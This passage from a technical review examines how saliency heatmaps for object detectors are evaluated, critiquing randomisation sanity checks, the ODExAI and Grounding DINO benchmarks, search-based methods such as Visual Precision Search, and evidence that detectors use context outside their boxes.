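where μ is a map's mean in the patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.04 and C₂ at 0.0009, a common choice for values between 0 and 1, the second factor is 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.01. A program that produced random speckle would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their success in this test may come from the noise.

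Binder and colleagues also show that strongly active features tend to keep contributing strongly even when the layers above them have random weights. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. By their theorem, the chance that the weak group makes the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%. Regions that barely activated the lower layers will therefore mostly stay unimportant after scrambling, and a faithful heatmap should still show low values there.

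Shortcut connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues reset single layers of ResNet-34, a classifier with such shortcuts, its class scores remained correlated with the original ones. The network had changed only in part, so a heatmap that changed completely would have misrepresented it. Many detectors use backbones with shortcut connections.

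Binder and colleagues found a discrepancy on 1,000 photographs that fits these objections. Guided backpropagation did badly in the weight-scrambling test, but clearly better than the gradient methods in a test that blurred the hottest patches and recorded the fall in the class score. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a heatmap responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that do.

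*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two versions of the test that try to fix its scoring. One uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise, and the other drops the similarity measure. Researchers still use the original version on classifiers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, reset the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that the maps of one method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The paper cites Binder and colleagues' criticism and treats the test only as a complementary check.

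### Three detectors and fifteen photographs

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both tests to object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They used three detectors trained on COCO, namely Faster R-CNN and two one-stage detectors, SSD and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. For each detector they made heatmaps with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and smoothed versions of both, which average the maps for several noisy copies of the image. They did not test Grad-CAM. Some maps explained the class score and others a single box coordinate, such as the position of the left edge.

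They reset the weights from the output downwards until the whole detector was random, and judged the final maps by eye on 15 photographs. A map earned a point for each criterion it met and lost a point for each it failed:

- it does not look like the output of an edge detector
- it does not highlight only the object in question
- it highlights more than one object
- its texture differs from that of the original map
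- it has no artificial patterns, such as grids or parallel lines
- its raw values cover a different range from before

A method that earned at least one point got a bonus point, so the maximum was 7. The plain and smoothed versions always scored the same.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | none |
| SSD | 5 | 5 | looks like edge detection |
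| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 | artificial patterns; for guided backpropagation also the same texture and no spread to other objects |

As Faster R-CNN's weights became random, an artificial checkerboard pattern appeared in its maps. The pattern raised the SSIM between guided backpropagation's maps for the trained and the random detector, even though its centre moved. A pattern that persists regardless of the weights probably comes from the network's structure. Grad-CAM would remove a regular grid from the gradients because it averages them within each channel, but formulas that work position by position, such as HiResCAM's, could keep it.

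Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that passing depends more on the detector than on the heatmap method. Their explanation of EfficientDet's result weakens this conclusion for guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation differs from plain gradients only at units that set negative values to zero, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. Its perfect score on that detector is therefore a score for plain gradients, which had already passed in 2018. Integrated gradients also did best on EfficientDet, so the detector may still matter, but the method met only one more criterion there than on SSD. The maps from the scrambled EfficientDet were also mostly noise, and Binder and colleagues showed that noisy maps can easily score well.

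The paper also gives conflicting verdicts. According to its results section, all the methods passed for all the detectors because the maps changed, but according to the figure captions and conclusion, Faster R-CNN failed. With 15 photographs and no threshold set in advance, a reader can't tell which is right.

For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues used sonar images of marine debris, such as chains and drink cartons, because training on COCO would have taken too long. They trained one SSD on the correct annotations and another on random class labels and noisy box coordinates. The second detector's maps looked smoother or patchier, and in the examples the highest raw values for the two detectors differed by more than ten orders of magnitude. For some objects, though, the maps differed only in strength and texture, so they suggest testing each class separately. All four methods passed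 the test. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that only EfficientDet passed both tests, but they ran the label test only on SSD.

### D-RISE and the CAM methods

Unlike a scrambled classifier, which still outputs a score for "bird", a scrambled detector will probably report no box around the left cup, so the experimenter has to decide what the second heatmap should explain. A gradient method can follow the same raw prediction as before. D-RISE can look for the prediction that best matches the original detection, as it does in masked photographs.

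Petsiuk and colleagues ran the weight test on D-RISE and report that the maps became unintelligible. They give no measurements or example maps for this test, and no comparison with Grad-CAM. D-RISE was almost certain to pass, because it builds its map entirely from the detector's outputs. If the best match is equally poor under every mask, all the masks get the same weight and only speckle remains. Passing therefore doesn't show that D-RISE ranks the regions of a photograph correctly.

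*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) tested a fully random network and one with a trained backbone but a random decoder, the part that turns image features into boxes. The fully random network produced meaningless heatmaps. With only the decoder random, the heatmaps were very noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects. The paper counts both results as passes, but the second also shows that some heat can land on objects when the decoder has learned nothing, as Binder and colleagues' argument about strong activations would predict.

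Tests of CAM methods on detectors are rare. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023, *G-CAME*) ran both the cascading and the independent version on their own method, which multiplies a Grad-CAM-style map by a round, soft-edged spot centred on the target's grid cell. They reset five layers of YOLOX, a one-stage detector, and judged from example images that the maps depended on the weights. But if the experimenter follows the same raw prediction before and after the reset, the spot stays on the same cell whatever the weights are. Only its size and the pattern under it can change, so the test can't show whether the detector relied on that location.

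No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested plain Grad-CAM on a detector in this way. In the closest study, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration trained Faster R-CNN to find lesions in synthetic mammograms and randomised some of its layers. They compared Eigen-CAM with Ablation-CAM, which weights each channel by how much the score falls when the channel is switched off. Ablation-CAM's maps changed more consistently, and Lago and colleagues judged it more faithful, partly because of a further test in which they masked the hottest region.

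Eigen-CAM's result in such a test depends heavily on which layers the experimenter resets. The method computes its heatmap only from one layer's feature maps, so resetting every layer above that one would leave the heatmap unchanged, even though the detector could no longer find a lesion.

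## Two benchmarks in which localisation and faithfulness scores disagree

In ODExAI, an evaluation framework that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025, the method that put the most heat inside the boxes scored worst on faithfulness, measured by the difference between insertion and deletion scores. This held for both detectors and both datasets tested. In a comparison on Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text prompt, some methods had more than twice the insertion score of others, yet all of them put a similar share of heat inside the box.

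### How G-CAME and D-CLOSE make their maps

G-CAME has the best localisation scores in ODExAI. Its developers, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Concise Explanations for Object Detection with Gaussian-Class Activation Mapping Explainer*, multiply each weighted feature map by a Gaussian, a round spot that is 1 at its centre and fades smoothly towards 0:

H(p) = max(0, Σₖ Gₖ(p) · wₖ · Aₖ(p))

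Here wₖ is Grad-CAM's averaged gradient for channel k, and Gₖ is the spot. The paper sums the channels with negative weights separately and subtracts the result. Taken literally, this adds heat wherever there is evidence against the class, because subtracting a negative number raises the total.

G-CAME uses the gradient to position the spot. In YOLOX, the final layers process each grid cell separately, so the gradient is nonzero at only one cell, and the spot goes there. In Faster R-CNN, many cells have a nonzero gradient, and G-CAME centres the spot on the cell with the highest value. The spot's width depends on the strength of the gradient and the coarseness of the grid, not on the size of the box.

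D-CLOSE is a masking method that keeps D-RISE's similarity score but hides segments of similar colour instead of grid cells. Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the photograph into segments at five scales, from 150 segments to 2,400.
2. At each scale, hide random sets of segments 800 times and weight each mask by how well the detection survives.
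3. Divide each pixel's total by how often the masks left it visible.
4. Merge the five maps one after another. At each step, add the next map to the merged one and multiply the sum by the next map.

The multiplication in the last step sharpens the heatmap. If all five maps were identical, a pixel with half the hottest pixel's heat would end up with a tenth of the hottest pixel's heat. Suppose the object's box covers 10% of the image and has a heat of 1, while the rest has 0.5. The box then holds 18% of the total heat before merging and 53% afterwards. The order of the pixels stays the same, so the insertion and deletion scores do not change.

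Truong and colleagues' own measurements on YOLOX come close to such a disagreement. Adding the merging step raised in-box energy, which measures localisation, from 13.4% to 35.5%, but raised insertion minus deletion, which measures faithfulness, only from 0.874 to 0.881.

### The ODExAI results

The table gives three scores in each cell: the pointing game, in-box energy, and insertion minus deletion.

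| Detector and dataset | G-CAME | D-CLOSE | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 96.1% / 70.1% / 0.549 | 88.5% / 36.1% / 0.863 | 84.1% / 20.7% / 0.715 |
| YOLOX, COCO | 94.3% / 67.2% / 0.644 | 87.9% / 35.5% / 0.881 | 86.6% / 18.5% / 0.769 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 95.1% / 57.8% / 0.250 | 82.9% / 31.8% / 0.655 | 80.1% / 29.9% / 0.577 |
| YOLOX, PASCAL VOC | 94.0% / 58.4% / 0.329 | 81.5% / 29.2% / 0.676 | 79.0% / 28.1% / 0.672 |

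G-CAME is first on both localisation scores and last on insertion minus deletion in every row. D-CLOSE beats D-RISE on all three measures. G-CAME is also faster, taking 0.54 seconds per object with Faster R-CNN on COCO, compared with 71 seconds for D-CLOSE and 99 for D-RISE.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between localisation and faithfulness, and advise users to choose a method according to their task. But a detector already gives its users the box, so better localisation in the heatmap does little to make up for lower faithfulness. There is a real trade-off between faithfulness and speed.

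Some of these figures probably come from earlier work by Truong and colleagues. The YOLOX results on COCO for D-CLOSE and D-RISE largely match theirs, including a running time of 98.67 seconds for D-RISE. However, Truong and colleagues used 5,000 masks for D-RISE, while the ODExAI paper reports 2,000, which are unlikely to take exactly as long on the same type of graphics card. The other three rows are therefore better evidence than the YOLOX row for COCO.

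Two of the three ODExAI authors also worked on methods that the benchmark compares. Hung Nguyen helped develop both G-CAME and D-CLOSE, and Hung Cao co-authored the 2024 paper on G-CAME. This overlap is a reason for caution about the ranking of D-RISE, the only method from outside the group, particularly as it ran with fewer masks than its developers used. The overlap doesn't explain why G-CAME and D-CLOSE swap places between the two kinds of score, because the group had a stake in both methods.

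G-CAME had already scored worse than D-RISE in its developers' own test. They replaced the hottest 20% of pixels with the image's average value and measured how far the class score times IoU fell. The average fall was 42.3% for D-RISE and 36.8% for G-CAME. In an earlier version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that removing pixels penalises maps with connected regions, because an edge feature such as a dog's tail is easier to recognise than the middle of its body. But if the detector relies on the tail, a map centred on the body is less faithful and should score lower. Song and colleagues' results for solid patches also count against this explanation.

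### What the Gaussian adds to the scores

In the sink and tap example, the spot can improve localisation without making the map more faithful. Suppose the detector relies mostly on the tap and a Grad-CAM map shows this correctly. G-CAME then places a spot on the centre of the basin. The values below are for a spot with a standard deviation of one grid cell.

| Position | Heat before | Value of the spot | Heat after |
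|---|---|---|---|
| Tap, outside the box | 6 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Basin, top | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Basin, centre | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Basin, bottom | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

In-box energy rises from 40% to 80%, and the hottest point moves from the tap to the basin. Covering the tap would still harm the detection just as much, because the spot changes only the heatmap.

A Gaussian spot that isn't combined with any heatmap would also score well on localisation. If it sits at the centre of a square box and its standard deviation is 36% of the box's width, about 70% of its heat falls inside the box, which matches G-CAME's in-box energy for Faster R-CNN on COCO. The ODExAI comparison has no such control, although Nguyen and colleagues propose measuring methods against a deliberately bad baseline in future.

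Comparing G-CAME with ordinary Grad-CAM is the closest thing to a direct test of the spot's effect. Truong and colleagues measured Grad-CAM with YOLOX on COCO and found an in-box energy of 26.9% and an insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.645. ODExAI gives 67.2% and 0.644 for G-CAME. In-box energy is about 40 points higher with the spot, while the faithfulness score is almost the same. The comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different layers.

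The spot is still useful when a Grad-CAM map marks both cups, because it removes the heat on the wrong one. But it suppresses all heat far from its centre, including heat on context that the detector used.

Object size can also move the two kinds of score in opposite directions. Truong and colleagues divided the COCO objects into three groups by the share of the image they covered. From the smallest group to the largest, D-CLOSE's in-box energy rose from 28% to 84%, while its insertion minus deletion fell from 0.91 to 0.66. Grad-CAM and D-RISE showed the same pattern. A large box contains more of the heatmap's energy by chance, and an experimenter has to remove more pixels before a large object disappears. Both trends affect the average for a whole dataset, but neither shows that the maps for large objects are more or less faithful than those for small ones.

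### A search for the best order of regions

The comparison on Grounding DINO involves a different kind of method, which searches for the regions that best restore a detection. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, divide the image into 100 segments and rank them with two scores. Let f(S) be the highest value of IoU times class score that the detector gives any box when only the regions in S are visible. The search maximises

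F(S) = f(S) + 1 − f(all regions except S).

The first part, the clue score, is high when the visible regions are enough to restore the detection. The rest, the collaboration score, is high when hiding those regions removes the detection.

The search is greedy. It tries every region on its own, keeps the one with the highest F, then tries adding each remaining region, and continues until all 100 are ranked. This takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 trials. Each trial needs two detector runs, one with S visible and one with S hidden, so each explanation takes 10,100 runs.

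Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) shorten the search in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*. PhaseWin tests all the remaining regions once, keeps the best, discards those that gained far less, and then retests only a small window of promising candidates before the next full round. With 100 regions, it needed 2,853 runs on average. Gu and colleagues report that PhaseWin achieves over 95% of the full search's faithfulness with about 20% of the computation. With 50 regions on COCO, however, it reached 92% of the full search's insertion score with 21% of the runs.

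The table shows Chen and colleagues' results for Grounding DINO on COCO, with 100 regions for the two search methods. They sampled five correctly detected objects per class, or about 400 in all.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Pointing game | In-box energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.211 | 0.178 | 19.1% | 12.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.244 | 0.153 | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| ODAM | 0.310 | 0.052 | 54.3% | 20.3% |
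| D-RISE | 0.441 | 0.040 | 95.0% | 18.5% |
| PhaseWin | 0.514 | 0.041 | 98.9% | 16.3% |
| Visual Precision Search | 0.546 | 0.038 | 98.9% | 20.5% |

ODAM and Visual Precision Search have almost the same in-box energy, but their insertion scores are 0.31 and 0.55. PhaseWin has lower in-box energy than ODAM but a much better insertion score. The pointing game, however, ranks the methods in nearly the same order as insertion. On this detector, then, in-box energy fails to separate the methods, but that failure does not extend to all localisation scores.

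One reason may be how Visual Precision Search turns its ranking into heat. Each region's heat is the previous region's heat minus the absolute change in F when the search added the new region. If the first three regions change F by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.02, the second contributes the most but ends up 0.6 cooler than the first and only 0.02 warmer than the third. This doesn't affect insertion or deletion, but it does change in-box energy.

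All the rows except PhaseWin's exactly repeat the figures in Chen and colleagues' paper. Ruoyu Chen is first author of that paper and project leader of the later one, so the second table doesn't independently replicate the first.

### When the method optimises the score

Gu and colleagues define the goal of a heatmap as finding the order of regions with the largest insertion area:

Σⱼ (area of region j / area of the image) · f(first j regions).

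At each step, the clue score is highest for the region that most raises the next point on the insertion curve, and the collaboration score is highest for the region that most lowers the next point on the deletion curve. Comparing these methods with Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion therefore mainly tests how well their search worked.

Chen and colleagues also tested the two scores separately. With only the collaboration score, deletion was 0.038, as good as with both, but insertion was 0.363, well below D-RISE's 0.441. With only the clue score, insertion was 0.537, but deletion was 0.080, worse than ODAM's. Each score mainly improved the measure it resembles, and the lead over D-RISE on insertion depended entirely on the clue score.

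A reasonable defence of this is that if a faithful ranking is by definition one whose top regions restore the detection fastest, a method should maximise that speed. Gradient methods estimate it indirectly, and it would be odd to mark a method down for measuring it. Extra computation doesn't explain Visual Precision Search's lead either. With 50 regions, it reached an insertion score of 0.520 in about 2,550 runs, whereas D-RISE used 5,000 runs to reach 0.441.

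The defence depends on whether the detector's response to a mostly hidden image shows what it relied on in the full image. A greedy search picks the largest of up to 100 responses at each step. Some of those responses may be large because a segment looks like a cup without its surroundings, not because the detector relied on that segment in the original photograph.

Chen and colleagues tested their search on COCO objects that the detector had misclassified. For 69.7% of them, the search found a set of regions that gave the correct label and a well-placed box when the rest of the photograph was hidden. D-RISE's maps did so for 50.3%. Such regions can reveal distracting background, but the detector's output for them also differs from its output for the whole photograph.

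The theoretical argument for the greedy search has also failed. Chen and colleagues assumed diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds less to F when more of the image is already visible. Under that assumption, the greedy search would always reach at least 63% of the best possible F for any given number of regions. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that F can't have diminishing returns unless every region contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others.

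Suppose f is 0 with nothing visible, 0.5 with only a cup's handle visible, 0.7 with everything except the handle, and 0.9 for the complete photograph. Adding the handle first raises the clue score by 0.5 and the collaboration score by 0.2. Adding it last raises them by 0.2 and 0.5. The total gain is 0.7 both times, and any other region's total gain is also the same whether it is added first or last. So if gains could only shrink as more regions were added, they would have to stay constant, which is the independence assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg linked to erasure tests. The search may still work well in practice, but it no longer has this guarantee.

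An independent test would need a measure that the search did not optimise. The experimenter could search with one fill colour and one set of segments, then score the map with a different fill colour and patches of another shape. If the lead over D-RISE remained, it would be less likely to come from the detector's reaction to particular masks. A test with a planted marker would be better. Yamauchi and colleagues ran one in which the greedy method VX-CODE found both the marker and the object, but nobody appears to have run such a test on Visual Precision Search or PhaseWin.

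A milder version of the same problem affects ODExAI. D-CLOSE and D-RISE build their maps by hiding parts of the image, as the insertion and deletion metrics also do. G-CAME never runs the detector on an altered image. However, the masking methods don't search for the best score, so this probably accounts for only part of their lead.

### Which rankings hold across detectors

In their 2026 paper on EIVE, Xiang and colleagues tested several of these methods on five DETR-type detectors, which allows a wider check of the rankings. The table combines their COCO results with those for YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and Grounding DINO from the papers discussed above.

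| Methods compared | Higher insertion score | Higher in-box energy |
|---|---|---|
| D-CLOSE and G-CAME | D-CLOSE on both detectors | G-CAME on both |
| D-RISE and Grad-CAM | D-RISE on all seven | Grad-CAM on six, D-RISE on Grounding DINO |
| ODAM and D-RISE | ODAM on four, D-RISE on two | ODAM on all six |
| Visual Precision Search and D-RISE | Visual Precision Search on all six | Visual Precision Search on all six |

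D-RISE scores higher than Grad-CAM on insertion, but Grad-CAM scores higher on in-box energy for every detector except Grounding DINO. The insertion result is the most widely tested of these results.

The order of ODAM and D-RISE is much less stable across detectors. Their insertion scores are effectively tied on the original DETR, but D-RISE scores far higher on Grounding DINO. The rank of SSGrad-CAM++ changes even more. It had the best insertion score on Faster R-CNN in Yamauchi's comparison, but did worse than ordinary Grad-CAM on Grounding DINO. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results of gradient methods on Grounding DINO to its mixing of text and image information, which affects the gradients. The ranking of gradient methods on one detector is therefore not a reliable predictor of their ranking on another.

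Visual Precision Search looks for regions that give a high insertion score, but it doesn't always get the highest one. On ExDark, a dataset of photographs taken in low light, D-RISE scored higher on both detectors that Xiang and colleagues tested (0.367 against 0.343, and 0.280 against 0.266). The gap was larger on the street scenes of Cityscapes with Deformable DETR, at 0.171 against 0.087. Xiang and colleagues divided each image into only 50 regions. In a Cityscapes image of 2,048×1,024 pixels, the average region has the area of a square 205 pixels wide, which is far too coarse for a distant pedestrian.

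Coarse regions may also explain why the pointing-game score for Visual Precision Search fell from 99% on Grounding DINO to between 28% and 40% on the five DETR-type detectors. All pixels in a region have the same heat, so every pixel in the hottest region ties for hottest, and the score can depend on which one the software picks. But the method scored 98% on Grounding DINO with 50 regions, so coarseness alone can't explain the fall. The two research groups may have broken ties differently, in which case much of the difference would be unrelated to the heatmaps or the detectors.

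## Pixels outside the box that a detection depends on

The pointing game and in-box energy both assume that the evidence for a detection lies in its box. *You Only Explain Once* calls this a "non-controversial assumption", on the grounds that the box contains all the information needed to classify the object. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025), written two years later by three of the same researchers, tested this assumption by looking for small sets of pixels that were enough to produce a detection. For most detections, the set it found extended beyond the box.

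### Finding a minimal sufficient pixel set

A set of pixels is sufficient if the model gives its original output when only those pixels are visible and a masking value, such as black, replaces all the others. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. Writing f(S) for the output when only the set S is visible, and I for the whole image, the two conditions are

f(S) = f(I), and f(S′) ≠ f(I) for every smaller set S′ within S.

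Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use this as their definition of an explanation. An exact search would have to test far too many subsets, so their program, ReX, approximates it:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and run the model on every combination of them, masking the rest.
2. Give each rectangle a score of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient combination that includes it. If there is none, the score is zero.
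3. Divide the high-scoring rectangles again, down to fewer than ten pixels. Repeat from 20 random starting divisions and average the scores to rank the pixels.
4. Start with a fully masked image and restore pixels in order of rank until the original output returns.

Suppose a detector responds to four equal parts of the kitchen photograph as follows.

| Visible parts | Sink detected? |
|---|---|
| Tap and middle of the basin | yes |
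| Left, middle and right of the basin | yes |
| Tap, left and right of the basin | no |
| Any other pair, or any single part | no |

The tap and the middle of the basin each score 1/2, because together they are enough for the detection. The left and right of the basin each score 1/3. ReX therefore restores the tap and the middle first and stops there, so half of its set, the tap, lies outside the sink's box.

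Step 4 stops at the first success and does not go back to remove unnecessary pixels. The sets are therefore only approximately minimal and may include pixels that contribute nothing.

### How often the set leaves the box

Navaratnarajah and colleagues used COCO images in which the detector reported exactly one object. They found one set of pixels per image with a version of ReX adapted to boxes, then calculated the share of those pixels that lay inside the detector's box. RT-DETR is a faster relative of DETR.

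| Detector | Detections | Set not fully inside | Set entirely outside | Average share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 5,437 | 62% | 0.9% | 86% |
| RT-DETR | 2,717 | 63% | 6.7% | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 560 | 70% (published as 75%) | 0.4% | 88% |

The published percentages for Faster R-CNN add up to 106%, which is consistent with dividing counts from 560 detections by 530. Dividing by 560 instead gives the 70% in the table. The last column combines the paper's averages for separate confidence ranges, weighted by the number of detections in each range.

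A set that is not fully inside the box may have only a few pixels outside it. Faster R-CNN has the most sets that cross the edge of the box, but also the highest average share of pixels inside it. For the YOLO sets that are not fully inside, the average share inside is about 78%.

More confident detections had a larger share of their pixel set inside the box. For YOLO, the average share rose from 53% in the lowest confidence range to 94% in the highest. The rank correlation between confidence and this share was about 0.3 for YOLO and RT-DETR. It was 0.11 for Faster R-CNN, but nearly all of that detector's confidence scores were above 0.9, so there was little variation to correlate. Even among YOLO detections with a confidence above 0.85, 55% of the sets included pixels outside the box.

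The low overlap between set and box, which Navaratnarajah and colleagues also cite as a sign that detectors use context, mainly shows that the sets are small. They measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, and it averaged 0.28 for YOLO's most confident detections. A set that lay entirely inside the box and covered a sixth of it would score about the same, 2 × 1 / (1 + 6) = 0.29.

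Altering pixels in the full photograph is a more direct test. Changing the part of the set outside the box removed a YOLO detection in 3.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for the part inside. The outside part is usually much smaller, so a lower rate is expected. For RT-DETR, both rates were around 0.1%. A detection counted as removed only if it disappeared, so a fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 would not have been recorded. For this test, the paper gives no comparison with changing the same number of outside pixels that were not in the set, so the 3.3% shows that outside pixels can matter, but not that those in the set matter more than their neighbours.

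### Other reasons for pixels outside the box

A set of pixels may be sufficient for a detection without being necessary. In the sink example, ReX's set includes the tap, but covering the tap would not remove the detection, because the three parts of the basin are also enough. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which a small patch was enough to classify the object, yet removing that patch did not lower the classifier's confidence.

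Such cases are common for classifiers. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) found more than one non-overlapping sufficient set for about 92% of 3,923 ImageNet pictures. When they required each set to reach at least 90% of the original confidence, the figure fell to 48%. In one picture labelled "tennis racket", part of the player's shorts was enough to produce the label, with slightly higher confidence than either of two sets that included part of the racket.

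Navaratnarajah and colleagues knew of no tool that could find several sufficient sets for a detector, so some of their detections may have had a second one entirely inside the box. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) explains that, for classifiers, ReX can also compute a larger set that is both sufficient and necessary. Removing that set from the full image changes the output, so computing such a set for detectors would give better evidence of what a detection depends on.

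The masking value also affects which pixels are sufficient. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, note that virtually every image ReX creates is unlike the training data, and that a model's confidence on a sufficient set can be very low. In their comparison of 15 classifiers, the average set covered about 5% of the image for one model and 25% for another. They suggest that set size partly reflects how well a model handles masked images. A strip of counter could therefore be in the sink's set because the detector handles a basin on a plain black background badly, even if the strip adds little to the detection in the original photograph.

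No masking value avoids this problem. According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), there is no theoretical justification for treating any value as uninformative. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each region with its own average colour hid less from a classifier than using one colour everywhere. *3D ReX* (2025), which presents a version for brain scans, states that the right choice often depends on the data, the task and the model. *Out-of-the-box* does not report how its percentages change with a different masking value.

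Some outside pixels may only mark where the object ends. A detector has to place the edges of a box, and *You Only Explain Once* suggests that this affects the shape of the sets, which were rectilinear even for apples. To locate the rim of a cup, for example, the detector may need a thin strip of the wall behind it. If a set covered a box 60 pixels wide and 60 pixels high, plus a 3-pixel margin on every side, 3,600 of its 4,356 pixels (83%) would be inside the box. That is close to YOLO's average of 86%, so a thin margin could produce a similar average even if the sets included no taps, roads or other objects. Recounting with slightly larger boxes would show how many sets extend beyond such a margin.

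Edge pixels cannot explain the sets that lie entirely outside the box. These made up 6.7% of RT-DETR's sets, or about 180 detections, most of them with high confidence. They could be strong examples of the detector relying on context, but masking can also reveal a different object. In *You Only Explain Once*, YOLO missed several yellow bottles in a photograph and then found them when the researchers cropped it. The definition of sufficiency in *Out-of-the-box* comes from classifiers and does not specify how closely the box detected after masking must match the original. Some of the outside sets may therefore contain a second object of the same class.

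### Average D-RISE maps by class

A single heatmap or set of pixels can extend outside the box by accident, so a pattern that recurs over many photographs is better evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues looked for such patterns by averaging D-RISE maps. For each COCO class, they cropped the map of every detected object to the object and some of its surroundings, resized the crops to the class's average size and averaged them. They did this for YOLOv3 on about 40,000 images and for Faster R-CNN on 5,000.

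The average map for people was hottest on the upper body, while heat for giraffes spread over the whole animal. For some classes, heat was relatively high outside the box, as with sinks and their taps. Individual maps also showed a detector using ski poles to find skis.

Random speckle largely cancels out in an average, and a thin strip around the edge would not produce heat specifically above sinks. The tap is therefore a more convincing example of context than a set that just crosses the edge of a box. However, the average doesn't measure how many sinks the detector would miss without their taps. It also comes from masked images, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the sufficient sets.

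### Detectors on changed backgrounds

Researchers can measure a detector's use of context without a heatmap by keeping the object and changing its surroundings. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) did this with five detectors, including Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR and YOLO26. They took COCO images with one annotated object and replaced the background with a photograph of another scene that contained no detectable objects. The number of missed objects rose by between 90% (Deformable DETR) and 227% (Faster R-CNN).

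These are relative increases. A detector that originally missed 10 objects in 100 would miss 19 after the smallest increase and 33 after the largest, so it would still find most of them.

A plain coloured background did much less harm, raising the number of misses by 13% on average, and one detector missed slightly fewer objects. The comparison is not exact, because the plain-background images kept all their annotated objects, so a bicycle could still appear with its rider. Even so, it suggests that a misleading background can do more harm than a plain one, so part of the damage from a new background may come from what it adds.

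Visible seams around the pasted objects could also cause misses. Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same trends with other ways of blending the images. They also checked 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO photographs, grouped by how often each object's class occurs in that type of scene. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical scenes than in the middle group, and 8% to 23% more in the most typical scenes, so a familiar background does not always help. This check does not rule out that objects in unusual scenes may also be smaller or partly hidden.

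The background mostly affected whether the detector produced a well-placed raw prediction at all. In the least typical of the new scenes, the share of objects that had a raw prediction with an IoU of at least 0.5 fell by 22.5%. Where such a prediction existed both before and after the change, its confidence fell by only 3.3%. A heatmap that explains only the class score of a surviving box could therefore miss much of context's effect.

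In a simulated street scene in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024), YOLOv8 found three of four vehicles, but only one after the researchers masked the road. This is a single image, and the mask may have disturbed the detector. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested models that name the object in a picture without drawing a box. Removing the natural background lowered their accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points, and they answered correctly from the background alone in 13.3% of cases. Those models relied mainly on the object but also used its surroundings.

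### Reading a low in-box energy

Low in-box energy can mean that the heatmap is poor, or that the heatmap is good and the detector uses context. The sufficient sets give a rough idea of how much context can lower the score. Heatmaps that spread their heat evenly over exactly the sets found for YOLO would average 86% in-box energy overall and 53% for the least confident detections. A score of 80% is therefore no reason to distrust a heatmap, and neither is 50% for a low-confidence detection.

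Context is much less likely to explain the averages of 10% to 20% that D-RISE and Grad-CAM often get on COCO. Faint background heat and heat on other objects of the same class probably account for most of the shortfall. This argument applies only to averages, because for an individual sink, most of the heat could correctly fall on the tap.

To check an individual map, an experimenter can cover the hot region outside the box and, separately, an equally large cool region at a similar distance. If the detection's score falls much further when the hot region is covered, the heat there is probably justified. If neither change affects the score, the heat may be misplaced, or the rest of the image may provide enough evidence. In the sink example, covering only the tap or only the left of the basin changes nothing, but covering both removes the detection. This shows that the detector can use the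 tap when part of the basin is hidden.

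## Human attention, and heatmaps as evidence in applied studies

A simple test of a heatmap is to cover a hot region and run the detector again, but many authors skip it and judge the heatmap by whether it looks sensible. This would be reasonable if detectors relied on the same parts of an image as people do. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined this idea in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* by recording where people looked and using the recordings as heatmaps.

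### Eye movements used as heatmaps

The volunteers searched driving photographs for cars, trucks and buses. They pressed the space bar when they thought they had found every vehicle, then clicked on a blank screen where they remembered seeing them. Forty-nine people viewed one set of 160 photographs, and 27 viewed another. The photographs were 1,024 pixels wide. Liu and colleagues blurred the recorded fixations with a standard deviation of 30 pixels and combined them into one human attention map per photograph.

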